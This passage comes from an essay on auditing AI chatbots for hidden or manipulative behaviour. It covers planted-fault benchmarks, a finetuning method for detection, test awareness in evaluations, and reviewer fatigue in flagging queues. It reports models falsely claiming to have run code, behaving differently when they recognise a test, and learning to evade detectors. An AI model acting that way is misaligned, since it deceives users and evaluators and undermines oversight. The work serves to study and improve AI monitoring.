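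Extra evidence sometimes made the investigator worse. When it was given transcripts from an automated auditing program called Petri, it identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, but it spent less effort on its own questions and its overall success fell to 30.9%. A detector therefore needs to be tested together with whoever will use it. AuditBench also has no harmless models as decoys. All 56 of its models have a hidden behaviour, and the investigator is told to find it, so the results are closer to measuring recall (how many hidden behaviours are found) than precision (how many reported behaviours are real).

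Testers also need to check that a model trained to have a behaviour actually shows it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) set criteria in advance for how clearly a model had to show its planted behaviour, and used the seven smaller AuditBench models that met them. Their method trains a model on examples of a suspected behaviour while changing only a small part of the model. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form tends to learn it faster than one that doesn't.

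The method distinguished all seven from the ordinary version of the model. It also worked on a fault that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, and the method recovered 64% of the effect of full training on that behaviour using 5% of the trainable parameters. It recovered none of the effect for angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search hadn't found in the model. These results are encouraging evidence that methods developed on planted faults can work on natural ones. But the auditor must already suspect the right behaviour, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

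Training a fault into a model can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models with a hidden decision rule and found that the models had become worse at conversation and that their written reasoning was easy to tell from the original model's. Retraining with a gentler method largely repaired this. The more a model's general abilities improved, the better a tool for reading internal activity tended to become at revealing the rule. A poor result on a damaged model may therefore understate how well a detector works. Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend checking that the behaviour is present, that general abilities are intact and that the model's output and internal activity still look natural.

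A record of what researchers trained into a model doesn't establish what the model intends, so planted faults don't refute Smith and colleagues. But many decisions don't depend on intent. The fitness company, for example, may want to know whether its chatbot has a hidden tendency to keep customers from leaving. If a detector finds such tendencies in varied planted cases and doesn't flag harmless decoys, its results would be useful evidence. Developers still have no test that could rule out that a model is deliberately deceiving its evaluators.

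### When the model recognises the test

A test also reveals little if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. Casper and Mindermann cite Apollo Research's evaluation of a Claude 4.6 model. The model mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo concluded the results couldn't provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. A model that recognises a test of a detector may produce few manipulative replies for the detector to find, and those it does produce may be role-play that differs from manipulation in real use.

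Making the tests more realistic helps. In a Petri audit, one model writes a scenario, plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's tool calls. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that audits became substantially more like real use when the auditing model used more computation to critique and revise its scenario, and when it worked within the software that surrounds a deployed model. However, part of the evidence for test awareness comes from the tested model's statements, and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

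The fitness company can check for a gap by comparing test conversations with real ones. Suppose the detector flags 3 in 1,000 real cancellation chats but none of 3,000 staged ones. If the staged chats were like the real ones, the company would expect about nine flags in them, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 8,000. Either the chatbot behaves better in staged chats or the staged customers are unlike real ones, and in both cases the test needs changing. The company could make staged chats more realistic by replaying the opening of real conversations, with the customers' permission, and letting the new model write the next reply.

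Training a model to avoid a detector's flags can teach it to evade the detector without making it less manipulative, so a developer should reserve at least one detector for testing only.

### The reviewer at the end of the queue

With a 1% false positive rate, the detector sends reviewers 10,890 conversations per million. At two minutes each, that is 363 hours of reading, nearly all of it harmless. A 0.1% rate reduces the reading to 63 hours. After hundreds of harmless conversations, a tired reviewer may start approving them without reading to the end. If the detector flags 90% of manipulative conversations and reviewers recognise only 80% of those, the whole system catches 72%.

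The company can measure this by adding planted cases to the queue without telling reviewers which ones they are, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted conversations, their true detection rate is probably between 67% and 89%. The company should also check when the misses occurred. Reviewers need shorter shifts if the misses cluster late in a shift, but may need better training if the misses are spread evenly.

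The planted cases should be rare and look like ordinary ones. Adding 2,000 of them to the queue of 10,890 would raise the share of manipulative conversations from 8% to 22%. Reviewers who find something in about one in five conversations will probably stay more alert than they would in normal work, so the test would overstate how well they normally perform. The queue should also include harmless decoys, because otherwise a reviewer afraid of missing a planted case could get a perfect score by flagging every conversation.

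### Cases that nobody should create

The most useful test cases would be conversations in which a chatbot seriously harmed someone, together with similar ones in which it didn't. Researchers can't ethically cause such harm, so they have to rely on simulated users, milder versions of these conversations with consenting volunteers, and cases that have already happened.

Casper and Mindermann compare field tests of AI systems to clinical drug trials, which start small and closely controlled before expanding to ordinary use. The fitness company could begin with staff, continue with a few hundred volunteers who have agreed to follow-up questions, and stop if anyone's exercise or mood changed sharply. If it already suspects that a pattern is harmful, it can test this by removing the pattern for a random group, as in the contingency experiment. If early results show those customers are better off,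 it should remove the pattern for everyone else without waiting for a more precise estimate.

These limits leave the test set without the cases where a miss would do the most harm. A detector might catch 95% of guilt trips aimed at simulated customers, but nobody would know its recall for messages to a customer who is starving herself. Complaints and incident reports can supply some of the missing cases. When a customer reports harm and agrees to share her conversations, the company can run the detector on them and check whether it would have raised a flag, and how many weeks before she complained.
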